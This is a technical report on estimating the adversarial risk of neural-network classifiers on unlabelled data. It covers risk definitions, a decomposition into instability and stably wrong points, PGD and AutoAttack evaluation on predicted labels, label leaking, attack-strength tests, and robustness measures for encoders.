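# Estimating adversarial risk on unlabelled points

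## Adversarial risk and the part of it that needs labels

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Neural-network classifiers are accurate on ordinary inputs, but a small, deliberate change to an input can make them answer wrongly, even when a person can't see the change. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Adversarial risk is the share of inputs on which some permitted change leads to a wrong answer, and researchers usually measure it on test inputs with their true labels. Part of this risk doesn't depend on the labels, because it concerns only whether the classifier's own answer can change. The sizes of this part and of the remainder, which does need labels, follow from the definitions and a short argument.

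### Clean risk, adversarial risk and missing labels

Write f for the classifier, x for an input and y for its true label. The clean risk is the probability that f(x) differs from y, for a random input from the population on which the classifier works. An adversary may submit, in place of x, any member of a perturbation set B(x). This set holds every changed version of x that the adversary may use, and x itself. The adversarial risk is then

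P( f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in B(x) ).

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, let B be any rule that assigns each input a set of inputs, its perturbation set. Image experiments mostly use a simpler set, the L-infinity ball, which contains every input x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most a fixed radius ε. The coordinates of a colour image are the red, green and blue values of its pixels. With ε = 8/255, a common choice, the adversary can change all of these values at once, each up or down by as much as 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

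Because x belongs to B(x), adversarial risk is never below clean risk, and it can be far higher. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, cite a model that was trained on perturbed pictures to make it robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy was 87% on clean pictures and 46% under attack at ε = 8/255. Its clean risk was therefore 13%, and its adversarial risk was at least 54%, since the attack may have missed some perturbations that cause errors.

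Both figures require labels, which are often missing where the risk matters most. A classifier in use receives unlabelled inputs, and there would be little need for it if people labelled them all. When an organisation moves a classifier to a new domain, say from one hospital's scanner to another's, the old labelled test set no longer represents the inputs that arrive. Labelling is also expensive. Uesato and colleagues point out that anyone can scrape images off the web, but labelling them means hiring people. Each label costs more when only a specialist can tell the right answer.

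### What counts as an adversarial error

The definition of adversarial risk given above is one of several in the literature. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort them by what the prediction on the perturbed input, f(x′), has to differ from, and that choice matters when labels are unavailable. Let c give the true label of every input, including perturbed ones, so that y = c(x).

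Under the *prediction-change* definition, the adversary succeeds with x′ if f(x′) ≠ f(x). This definition does not use the true label. The classifier's instability is the probability that B(x) contains such an x′, and x is a stable point if B(x) contains none.

Under the *corrupted-instance* definition, x′ succeeds if f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier must recover the original input's label from a corrupted copy, so the evaluator needs only the label of each original test input.

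Under the *error-region* definition, x′ succeeds if f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The evaluator therefore needs the true labels of perturbed inputs, in principle of every point in B(x), because the classifier could be wrong on any of them.

Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions that together make the three definitions agree. Initial correctness means that f(x) = c(x) for every original input x, and truth proximity means that no permitted perturbation changes the true label. Truth proximity alone is enough to make the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree.

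A small example shows how widely instability and error-region risk can differ. It uses a rule from a family that Diochnos and colleagues analyse, in which the answer is "yes" when certain bits of a random string all equal 1. Suppose the true label is "yes" exactly when bits 1, 5 and 8 are all 1, the classifier applies the same rule and so never errs, and the adversary can flip one bit. Of the eight equally likely patterns of those three bits, four (111, 011, 101 and 110) are one flip away from the opposite answer, so instability is 50%. The corrupted-instance risk is also 50%, because on those four patterns the adversary can obtain an answer that differs from the original's label. The error-region risk is zero, because every flip that changes the prediction also changes the true label.

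Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, object that the corrupted-instance definition assumes the label stays constant around x, and so penalises a classifier for correctly changing its prediction when the true label changes. They instead define adversarial risk using a reference classifier, such as human vision. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if f agrees with the reference on x, the reference gives x and x′ the same label, and f gives x′ a different label. An input that f already gets wrong is an ordinary error and adds nothing to their adversarial risk. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines an adversarial example in nearly the same way. Suggala and colleagues also study a variant that does not require the reference to give x and x′ the same label. With true labels as the reference, this variant equals the corrupted-instance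 risk minus the clean risk, which is the harm that the perturbation adds.

| Definition | x′ succeeds when | True labels needed | Result for the perfect three-bit classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | none | 50% |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | original input | 50% |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | perturbed inputs | 0% |
| Suggala and colleagues | f(x) = c(x) = c(x′) and f(x′) ≠ c(x) | original and perturbed inputs | 0% |

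Diochnos and colleagues favour the error-region definition, and in principle they have a case, because it is the only one of the three under which an adversary's success always means a misclassified input. They also distinguish defining a risk from approximating it, and allow that the other two definitions might serve as approximations. In practice, the error region is hard to measure because evaluators usually have no labels for perturbed points. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, choose the corrupted-instance definition for this reason, and Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, does so for much the same reason. This report therefore uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which adversarial risk is the probability that the classifier gives some member of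 B(x) a label other than the true label of x.

The distortion from this choice depends on how nearly truth proximity holds. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between the closest images of different classes in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images were 0.212 apart, and the closest test and training images were 0.220 apart, against a usual radius of 0.031. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the training distance was 0.737, against a radius of 0.1. SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, reached a comfortable separation of 0.094 only after they removed three of its 73,257 training examples, a pair of duplicates with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. So the perturbation sets of differently labelled images do not overlap, and some classifier could bring the corrupted-instance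 risk on these images to zero.

That is weaker than truth proximity, though, because the measurement concerns distances between real pictures. A perturbed picture need not resemble anything in the collection, and a person might still see a different object in it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a study with 40 human evaluators on pictures altered to change what a person sees. Where the alteration succeeded, models more resistant to ordinary adversarial examples agreed with the human labels less often. A classifier that keeps the old label on such a picture is correct under the corrupted-instance definition and wrong under the error-region one, so the working definition can undercount errors as well as overcount them. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies in which CIFAR-10 labels do not survive all perturbations larger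 than ε = 0.1, about three times the usual radius, and they leave open whether labels survive at the usual radius. The corrupted-instance reading looks reasonable for small radii on photographs but becomes doubtful at large radii, and an evaluator who uses another kind of perturbation has to justify it separately.

### Splitting adversarial risk in two

Take one input x with true label y, and ask whether any member of B(x) receives a label other than y.

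Suppose first that x is unstable. Then B(x) contains both x and some x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x). Since y can equal at most one of f(x) and f(x′), the classifier mislabels at least one point in B(x), so x counts towards adversarial risk whatever the value of y.

Now suppose that x is stable, so f assigns the label f(x) to every member of B(x). If f(x) = y, the adversary cannot cause an error. If f(x) ≠ y, f misclassifies every member, including x. A stable point therefore counts towards adversarial risk exactly when its prediction is wrong, in which case it is called a stably wrong point.

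Each input is either stable or unstable, so the two probabilities add up:

adversarial risk = instability + P( x is stable and f(x) ≠ y ).

The identity is exact for any number of classes and any shape of perturbation set. It also holds when the true label is partly random, because the argument for unstable points works for any label. It requires that f return one fixed label for each input and that x belong to B(x). If x were outside B(x), the classifier could be wrong at x but right at every point in B(x). The input would then be unstable even though B(x) contained no errors.

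Adversarial risk is one minus astuteness, a term that *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced for the fraction of inputs on which a classifier is both accurate and constant within a given radius. Yang and colleagues call a classifier "robust" at a point if its prediction is constant around that point, and "astute" if the prediction is also correct. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) uses "constant-in-the-ball" for the requirement that the prediction be correct at x and unchanged around it.

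Instability alone misses the stably wrong points, and the definition doesn't limit how many there are. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives the plainest example, a useless classifier that has zero instability because it outputs "dog" for every input. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to the prediction-change definition.

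In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) construct a toy problem in which one classifier's adversarial risk comes entirely from stably wrong points and another's comes entirely from instability. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into strips of width ε whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs and never changes its answer, so its instability is zero and its adversarial risk is 50%. The best classifier on clean inputs labels every strip correctly, but every input lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so its instability and adversarial risk are both 100%.

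Zhang and colleagues instead split adversarial risk into the clean risk and a boundary error, which is the probability that an input is correctly classified but close enough to the decision boundary for the adversary to push it across. This split is also exact, and it suits the design of training methods, but both terms depend on true labels. In the split by stability, only one term depends on labels, and an evaluator who knows which points are unstable does not have to label them.

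This argument depends on the adversary being worst-case. Liu relates accuracy, stability and robust accuracy for one fixed perturbation, such as a given kind of noise, and gets a different formula. If A is the accuracy and S is the share of predictions that the noise leaves unchanged, the formula gives an unbiased classifier a robust accuracy of A·S + (1 − A)(1 − S). The second product counts wrong predictions that the noise happens to correct. A worst-case adversary can leave x unchanged, so points that the classifier already gets wrong never count towards robust accuracy. Liu's formula also assumes that accuracy and stability are unrelated, which the identity does not.

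### Bounds from two simpler numbers

The stably wrong share depends on how much the wrong points and the stable points overlap. An evaluator often knows only the two separate rates, perhaps a clean risk from an earlier labelled test and an instability from unlabelled inputs, but these rates still bound the share.

For the lower bound, remove the stably wrong term from the identity. What remains is the instability, so adversarial risk cannot be smaller than that. Nor can it be smaller than the clean risk, since the adversary may submit x unchanged. For the upper bound, note that every stably wrong point is a wrong point, so the second term is at most the clean risk. Together:

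max(clean risk, instability) ≤ adversarial risk ≤ clean risk + instability.

Uesato and colleagues base their training method on the upper bound. They write adversarial risk as clean risk plus the increase that the adversary causes, and bound that increase by a "smoothness loss", which for the yes-or-no error is the instability. They observe that this term does not depend on labels, so a developer can reduce it with unlabelled data alone. Zhai and colleagues prove a version for finite samples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n labelled examples, adversarial risk is at most the sum of the instability, the error rate on those examples, a term for the richness of the family of classifiers, and 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n). For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 4 percentage points. The richness term is needed because the developer may have chosen the classifier to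 fit those same examples; an evaluator with fresh labels can omit it.

The gap between the two bounds on adversarial risk always equals the smaller of clean risk and instability. For an accurate but fragile classifier, instability therefore accounts for most of the adversarial risk. For example, the CIFAR-10 model has a clean risk of 13% and an adversarial risk of 54%. If the 54% is exact, its instability lies between 41% and 54%, so at least three quarters of its adversarial risk could be measured without labels. For a stable classifier, most of the adversarial risk depends on clean risk, which needs labels. If instability is 5% and clean risk is 16%, adversarial risk lies between 16% and 21%. Without any information about clean risk, the upper bound disappears, so an instability of 5% is compatible with any adversarial risk from 5% to 100%.

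### A worked example

Suppose we know exactly how unstable a classifier is on 10,000 unlabelled test inputs. Some permitted perturbation changes its prediction on 5,500 of them, and the other 4,500 are stable. Someone later labels all the inputs and finds that 1,600 of the original predictions were wrong, 360 of them on stable inputs.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
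| Unstable | 4,260 | 1,240 | 5,500 |
| Stable | 4,140 | 360 | 4,500 |
| Total | 8,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

The adversarial errors are the 5,500 unstable points and the 360 stably wrong ones, 5,860 in all, so adversarial risk is 58.6%. Without any labels, the evaluator knows that it is at least 55%. Adding the clean risk of 16% gives an upper bound of 71%, which is 12.4 points too high because it double-counts the 1,240 points that are both unstable and wrong.

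Measuring the error rate among stable points requires labels on those points. In the example, the model is wrong on 8% of stable points and 22.5% of unstable ones. Assuming that the overall error rate of 16% also holds among the 4,500 stable points would count 720 of them as stably wrong and give an estimate of 62.2%, which is too high.

The same table gives other figures that authors report as robustness. The boundary error of Zhang and colleagues and the simpler variant of Suggala and colleagues both measure the harm that the perturbation adds, which here is the 4,260 points that were right and unstable, or 42.6%. Some authors report robust accuracy only on inputs that the model first got right. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), which studies a classifier that learns from a stream of examples, does this in its main results, and its appendix uses these figures and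 the clean accuracy to derive figures for all inputs. In the example, robust accuracy on the inputs first classified correctly is 4,140 of 8,400, or 49.3%. Multiplying this by the clean accuracy of 84% gives 41.4% for all inputs, which is one minus the adversarial risk. The 49.3% is not comparable with another model's figure for all inputs.

### Bias, cost and coverage

The instability was known exactly in the example, but in practice an evaluator has to estimate it, along with anything learned about the stably wrong points. The estimation methods differ in three ways.

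The bias of an estimate is its systematic error, which depends on what is being estimated. If instability is 55% and adversarial risk is 58.6%, an estimate of 55% is correct for instability but 3.6 points too low for adversarial risk. The search for perturbations is a second source of bias. Uesato and colleagues note that nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly, and they report the result of a fixed attack, a procedure that looks for a harmful perturbation and may fail to find one that exists. If an attack finds only 5,000 of the 5,500 unstable points in a sample of 10,000, the estimate of instability falls from 55% to 50%. Substitute labels from another model can push an estimate in either direction. Estimates also vary by chance between samples. With 10,000 random inputs and an adversarial risk near 58.6%, this variation is about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence.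 Using more inputs reduces this variation but does not reduce bias.

Estimating adversarial risk can require true labels, computing time and access to the model. Some methods need the model's internal parameters, while others need only its answers. A method that needs less of one resource may need more of another. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* points out that, unlike accuracy, astuteness cannot be measured from a labelled test set alone, because the evaluator must also be able to certify that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. For large models, this certificate can be harder to obtain than the labels.

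An estimate's coverage is the set of points, perturbations and kinds of model it applies to. A result for the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 does not cover rotated pictures, which lie outside the ball even though a person would easily recognise them. Robust accuracy on initially correct inputs covers only those inputs, and selecting them requires labels. The population also matters. A stably wrong share of 3.6% from last year's labelled test set applies to this year's unlabelled inputs only if the classifier errs on stable points about as often as before.

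## Attacking the model's own prediction

An evaluator can estimate instability by searching each unlabelled input's perturbation set for a point with a different prediction and reporting the share of inputs on which the search succeeds. The usual searches use the true label y, and the only change needed is to replace it with the predicted label ŷ = f(x).

### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, call the gold standard of supervised attacks. PGD uses a loss, a number that is small when the model is confident in a given label and grows as its confidence falls. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input shows, for each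 pixel value, whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss, and how fast. For the L-infinity ball of radius ε, the attack on a predicted label runs as follows.

1. Run the classifier on x and store its answer ŷ, which stays fixed from here on.
2. Choose a random start x′ by adding to each coordinate of x an independent random number between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss L(x′, ŷ) and move every coordinate of x′ by a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss.
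4. Project x′ back into the ball: a coordinate that has moved more than ε from its value in x returns to the limit, and a value outside the valid pixel range returns to the end of that range.
5. Run the classifier on x′. If f(x′) ≠ ŷ, x is unstable and the search ends. Otherwise go back to step 3 until the steps run out, and then try again from a new random start.

For example, a pixel has a value of 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. A random start might put it at 125. If the gradient points upwards twice, the value goes to 127 and then 129, and the projection brings it down to 128.

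All coordinates move by the same amount because the L-infinity ball limits each one separately, so moving one coordinate less doesn't let the others move more. The random start helps because the gradient at x itself can be nearly zero or can lead to a poor local maximum of the loss. A coordinate has to travel 2ε to cross the ball, which takes eight steps at ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. If the step size times the number of steps is less than 2ε, the attack cannot reach some perturbations from some starts.

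### Inputs that the model already gets wrong

When the model classifies x correctly, the predicted and true labels are the same, so the two versions of the attack are too. They differ only on inputs that the model misclassifies. With true labels, such an input needs no search, because it already counts as an adversarial error. Without labels, the evaluator cannot tell that the prediction is wrong, so they still search for a perturbation that changes it. If they find one, the input counts towards adversarial risk, even if the new prediction is correct. The search misses inputs that the model misclassifies and whose predicted label stays the same under every allowed perturbation.

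An evaluator who mixes the two versions, by attacking the predicted labels but scoring the perturbed inputs against the true labels, can overestimate robustness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found this mistake in the published evaluation of one defence, a method meant to make a model robust. The attack changed some of the model's wrong answers to right ones, and the evaluation counted those inputs as robust. The defence's robust accuracy dropped drastically once the attack used the true labels.

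In the worked example, 1,240 of the 10,000 inputs are both wrong and unstable. If every successful attack on them ended at the true label, as it must when there are only two classes, this error would lead the evaluator to count 4,620 adversarial errors instead of 5,860 and report a risk of 46.2% instead of 58.6%. The evaluator can avoid this by counting every change of prediction as a success.

Attacking the true labels to measure instability also fails. When an input is misclassified, this attack pushes x′ further from the correct class, which does little to move it out of the wrong class where it started. An evaluator who wants to measure instability should therefore attack the predictions, even when labels are available.

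### Label leaking

Predicted labels also protect against label leaking, an artefact that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) discovered and named in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and mixed perturbed images into the training data, a method called adversarial training. They perturbed the images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε from x in the direction that raises the loss on the true label. The trained model classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly. It did better on test images perturbed by FGSM, classifying 86.2% correctly at ε = 2 and 88.7% at ε = 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

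Kurakin and colleagues believe that a single step based on the true label changes the image in such a simple and predictable way that the model learns to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked when the model correctly classifies an adversarial example built with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example built without it. The leak must have been large here, since accuracy rose by 12.1 points under attack. At least 12.1% of the test images therefore went from wrong to right, which is more than half of the 23.4% that the model misclassified when clean.

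The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues also trained and tested a model with a one-step attack that moves towards the class the model considers least likely. Its accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on perturbed ones. Leaking also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their results are more varied. In an older MNIST model, they found only 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to outweigh the errors the attack caused, which explains why nobody had noticed the effect before.

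Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against evaluating robustness with FGSM or any other method defined by the true label, and recommend replacing that label with the model's most likely prediction. Training with the one-step attack on the predicted class, however, improved robustness only slightly. The resulting model had 40.9% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 8, compared with 37.9% for a model without adversarial training and 76.2% for one trained with the least-likely-class attack.

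A year later, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, reported label leaking "even without providing true labels for adversarial images generation", but they left out the true labels only when generating images for training. They trained their CIFAR-10 model on images perturbed towards the least likely class, and the leak appeared when they tested it with FGSM, which uses the true label. Accuracy was 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM at ε = 16, but 90.7% under the least-likely-class attack of the same size. The result therefore doesn't undermine the advice to evaluate without true labels.

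Na and colleagues' explanation weakens the idea that the model has to see label-based perturbations in training before it can benefit from them. They compared the gradient at a clean image with the gradient at the same image after an FGSM step. For small steps, the correlation between the two turned slightly negative, so going further in the original direction could lower the loss again. A one-step attack cannot adjust for this change because it computes the gradient only once. If this explanation is right, the single step is as much a weakness as the label, and an evaluator who switches to predicted labels but keeps a one-step attack has solved only part of the problem. A multi-step attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 9.2% at ε = 4.

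These results also suggest a check that works without labels. A larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so true instability cannot fall as ε grows. Under FGSM, the accuracy of Na and colleagues' model rose from 86.0% at ε = 2 to 95.2% at ε = 16, although worst-case accuracy cannot rise with ε. If measured instability falls as the radius increases, the attack is missing perturbations that change the prediction.

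### Why measured instability is too low

Finding a perturbation that changes the model's prediction proves that an input is unstable, but a failed search does not prove it stable, since the attack may have missed one. Measured instability is therefore at most the true instability of the sample, and the gap can be large. An ImageNet model that Kurakin and colleagues trained with the one-step least-likely-class attack kept 74.5% accuracy against that attack at ε = 8. When they repeated the attack in many small steps, still without using the true label, a model trained in the same way kept only 3.0%. Repeating FGSM in small steps, which does use the true label, left 23.5%.

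A confidence interval for sampling error does not account for this gap. When an attack finds only 5,000 of the 5,500 unstable inputs in the worked example, the usual 95% interval runs from about 49% to 51% and excludes the correct value of 55%. A larger sample would make the evaluator more certain of the wrong value, because with a million inputs and the same attack, the interval would shrink to between 49.9% and 50.1%.

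The lower end of the interval remains valid. An attack can succeed only on unstable inputs, so a lower confidence limit computed from the successes is also a cautious lower limit for instability. Because adversarial risk is never below instability, it is a lower limit for adversarial risk as well. This holds even if the evaluator tuned the attack on the same inputs, since no attack can change the prediction on a stable input.

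An input counts as unstable if any attack from any start has changed its prediction, so adding attacks or starts can raise the total but never lower it. The evaluator has to combine the results input by input. If one attack breaks 40% of the inputs and another breaks 45%, together they break at least 45% and perhaps as much as 85%. Averaging the two rates would give 42.5%, which is less than the second attack breaks alone.

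Restarts have diminishing returns, which can be misleading. If one random start has a 50% chance of finding a perturbation for some input, five starts find one about 97% of the time. If the chance is 2%, five starts find one about 10% of the time and thirty starts about 45%. A sample usually mixes easy and hard inputs, so the measured instability climbs quickly and then levels off while many hard inputs remain undiscovered. A flat curve shows that this attack will find little more at this budget, but a different attack may still find more.

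### Combining attacks

Evaluators therefore combine attacks with different weaknesses. AutoAttack, the standard evaluation that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, adopted for their public leaderboard in 2021, runs four attacks in sequence:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the cross-entropy;
- the same version of PGD with a loss based on differences between the class scores, which does not change when a model multiplies all its scores by a constant;
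- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that leads to a chosen other class;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the inputs that earlier attacks failed to break. With true labels, the share of inputs left unbroken is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If predicted labels are used instead, every input enters the search, and the share broken is a lower bound on instability.

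Square Attack guards against a common failure in which PGD has no direction to follow because the model rounds its inputs or contains other steps that make the gradient zero almost everywhere. The model then looks stable. Croce and colleagues exclude such models from the leaderboard, along with models that give partly random answers or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack works reliably on them. For the remaining models, AutoAttack usually gave lower robust accuracies than the original publications reported.

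AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy can be far too high. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had broken more than 10% of the inputs after the gradient attacks had failed on them. This is suspicious, because an attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as one that uses only its outputs. They ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now warns the user whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. The warning also works on unlabelled inputs, since it depends only on which attack changed which predictions.

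Many researchers have tried their attacks on one CIFAR-10 model, and the best two results on its leaderboard differed by 0.03 percentage points. This agreement makes a large gap between the measured and true adversarial risk less likely, especially when the attacks work in different ways, but several attacks can still miss the same adversarial examples.

### Testing the attack itself

When an evaluator finds few unstable inputs, the model may be stable or the attack may be weak. To tell which, Zimmermann and colleagues propose planting a perturbation that is known to succeed and checking whether the attack finds it.

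Their binarization test builds a new two-class classifier around each test input x. It keeps every layer of the original network except the last, so whatever hinders an attack on the original model should also hinder it here. The tester draws random points well inside the ball around x and others on its boundary. Using the retained layers' outputs, the tester then trains a new last layer to give x and the inner points one label and the boundary points the other. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each sampled boundary point is a permitted perturbation that changes the prediction at x. Otherwise, the tester skips that input. The original attack then runs on the new classifier, and the test score is the share of inputs on which it changes the prediction. A perfect attack scores 1, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

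They applied the test to 13 published defences, and 11 of the original evaluations failed it. By the end of the study, all 13 evaluations were known to be too optimistic. One attack, which let the network's batch-normalisation statistics change during the search, scored 0.04. With this fault corrected and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%. Another defence tried to detect and reject adversarial inputs, but its evaluation had used an attack that ignored the detector. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector cut the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

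Two flawed evaluations passed the test, and neither shows a simple weakness of search. One attacked predicted labels but scored with true ones. The test cannot detect this mistake because the new classifier labels its own construction points perfectly, so the attack never starts from a wrong prediction. The other evaluation passed a test that was too easy, since random sampling from the ball found a planted perturbation more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore advise starting with the hardest version of the test, relaxing it until the attack reaches a near-perfect score, and comparing that score with the success rate of random sampling.

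The test works on unlabelled data because its two classes depend only on distance from x, so it needs no true labels. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a low instability, since perturbations of the real model may be harder to find than the planted ones. An attack that fails can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks broke the defences but still scored below the pass mark, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. The test can show whether to distrust a low instability, but it doesn't provide a correction.

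### Successes that do not hold in use

A successful attack proves instability only if the perturbed input belongs to B(x) and the attacked classifier is the one in use. If either condition fails, the estimate can be too high. For example, an attack may change pixel values by fractions of a step, and rounding them when the image is saved may undo the change in prediction.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) measured this error in a system at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Crystal collimators are bent crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam of the Large Hadron Collider. While a crystal rotates, two monitors record beam losses, and a neural network classifies each stretch of the recording to help operators find the right angle. Before passing each stretch to the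 network, the software rescales each channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then adds zeros in front to reach a fixed length.

Standard attack libraries perturb the network's input, which here is the rescaled and padded signal. Such an attack can change the padding, which no signal from the monitors could do. It can also produce a series whose mean is not 0 or whose standard deviation is not 1. Fink and colleagues prove that every ball around a rescaled input contains series that no recording could yield. They therefore built the rescaling and padding into the attacked model, so that the search perturbs the raw signal. For comparison, they ran attacks that left out parts of this preparation, and they checked every reported success in the complete pipeline.

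Their robust accuracy is the share of 296 test recordings on which the attack fails to change the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. Measured instability is one minus this share, and the table gives the converted figures. Foolbox and ART are open-source attack libraries, and all runs used PGD with the same settings.

| What the search could change | Library | Instability reported by the tool | Instability after the pipeline check |
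|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal, full preparation included | Foolbox | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Raw signal, full preparation included | ART | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Raw signal, rescaling fixed in advance | ART | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| Signal and padding | ART | 28.4% | 8.1% |
| Rescaled numbers, without correction | Foolbox | 90.5% | 23.3% |

In the last row, the tool reported that the prediction changed on nine recordings in ten, but about three quarters of these changes failed the check. The 23.3% that remained may still be somewhat too high, because Fink and colleagues describe the check as covering the padding and the size limit for each channel, while their intended perturbations must also consist mostly of noise that both channels share.

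The table also shows the downward bias. When ART could alter the padding, it reported an instability of 28.4%, but removing the invalid successes left only 8.1%, half of what ART found when it searched the correct set. The search had stopped at invalid successes on recordings where valid ones existed. Checking afterwards removes the invalid successes but does not recover the valid ones the attack missed, so the search itself should enforce the constraints. Even with the correct set, Foolbox changed the prediction on 61 recordings and ART on 48, so ART missed at least 13 unstable recordings.

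### What a run costs

An attack on predictions saves the cost of labels and spends computing time instead. For 10,000 inputs, 100 steps and 5 restarts, PGD needs up to

10,000 × 100 × 5 = 5,000,000

gradient evaluations. Each one runs the network forwards and then backwards, which takes roughly as much computation as three ordinary predictions. At 1,000 gradient evaluations per second, a speed chosen for illustration, the run takes about 83 minutes.

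The total is a maximum, because the search on an input ends at its first success. Stable inputs use the whole budget, so a stable model takes more evaluations than a fragile one. If 4,500 of the 10,000 inputs are stable, they alone require 2.25 million evaluations. Labels would save some of this work, because an evaluator who wants only the adversarial risk can skip every input that the model already gets wrong. An evaluator without labels can still save time by attacking only a well-chosen subset.

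PGD also requires access to the model's parameters, or at least to its gradients. Square Attack requires only outputs, so it can run against a model offered as an online service, but it needs many queries per input. Each new radius or kind of perturbation requires a new run.

### Encoders, which have no classes to flip

Many systems use an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation, instead of a label. Other developers build classifiers on top of the encoder. If the encoder is public, an attacker can download it and attack such a classifier without seeing it, for example by altering a picture of a cat until its representation resembles that of a dog. Since the encoder has no prediction to change, an evaluator needs another criterion for whether an attack succeeded.

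Petrov and Kwiatkowska replace the loss in PGD with a divergence d, a measure of how far apart two representations are, such as Euclidean distance. The untargeted attack searches for the x′ in B(x) that maximizes d(g(x′), g(x)), where g is the encoder. The targeted attack chooses another input z and minimizes d(g(x′), g(z)) instead. The steps and projection are the same as before. The untargeted attack must start away from x, because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at x, and the gradient there gives no direction.

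The raw distance a representation moves means little, because encoders differ in how large a move matters. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore compare it with distances between representations of unperturbed inputs. In the formulas below, x and z are random inputs, x* is x after the untargeted attack, x→z is x after being moved towards z, and z→x is z after being moved towards x.

- The universal quantile is the share of random pairs of clean inputs whose representations lie no further apart than g(x*) and g(x). At 99%, the attack has moved x further than the distance between almost any two unrelated pictures.
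- The relative quantile is d(g(x→z), g(z)) / d(g(x), g(z)), the fraction of the original distance that remains after a targeted attack.
- The breakaway risk is P( d(g(x*), g(z)) < d(g(x*), g(x)) ), the probability that the perturbed input ends up closer to a random other input than to its own original.
- The nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of perturbed inputs whose closest clean input in the dataset is still their own original.
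- The overlap risk is P( d(g(x), g(z→x)) < d(g(x), g(x→z)) ), the probability that a perturbed z looks more like x than a perturbed x does.
- The adversarial margin is [ d(g(x), g(z→x)) − d(g(x), g(x→z)) ] / d(g(x), g(z)), which is negative exactly when there is overlap.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested MoCo v2, an encoder that learns from unlabelled photographs, and three versions of it after a short period of adversarial training. One version was trained on targeted attacks, one on untargeted attacks, and one on attacks that maximise MoCo v2's own training loss. The researchers computed the label-free measures on a dataset of photographs without people. For comparison, they also trained simple classifiers on the representations and measured their accuracy on ImageNet. In a separate experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, they recorded how often a targeted attack made such a classifier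 mistake one animal for the other.

| Measure | MoCo v2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median universal quantile, 10 steps | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Median universal quantile, 50 steps | 99.9% | 75.4% | 30.4% | 3.4% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
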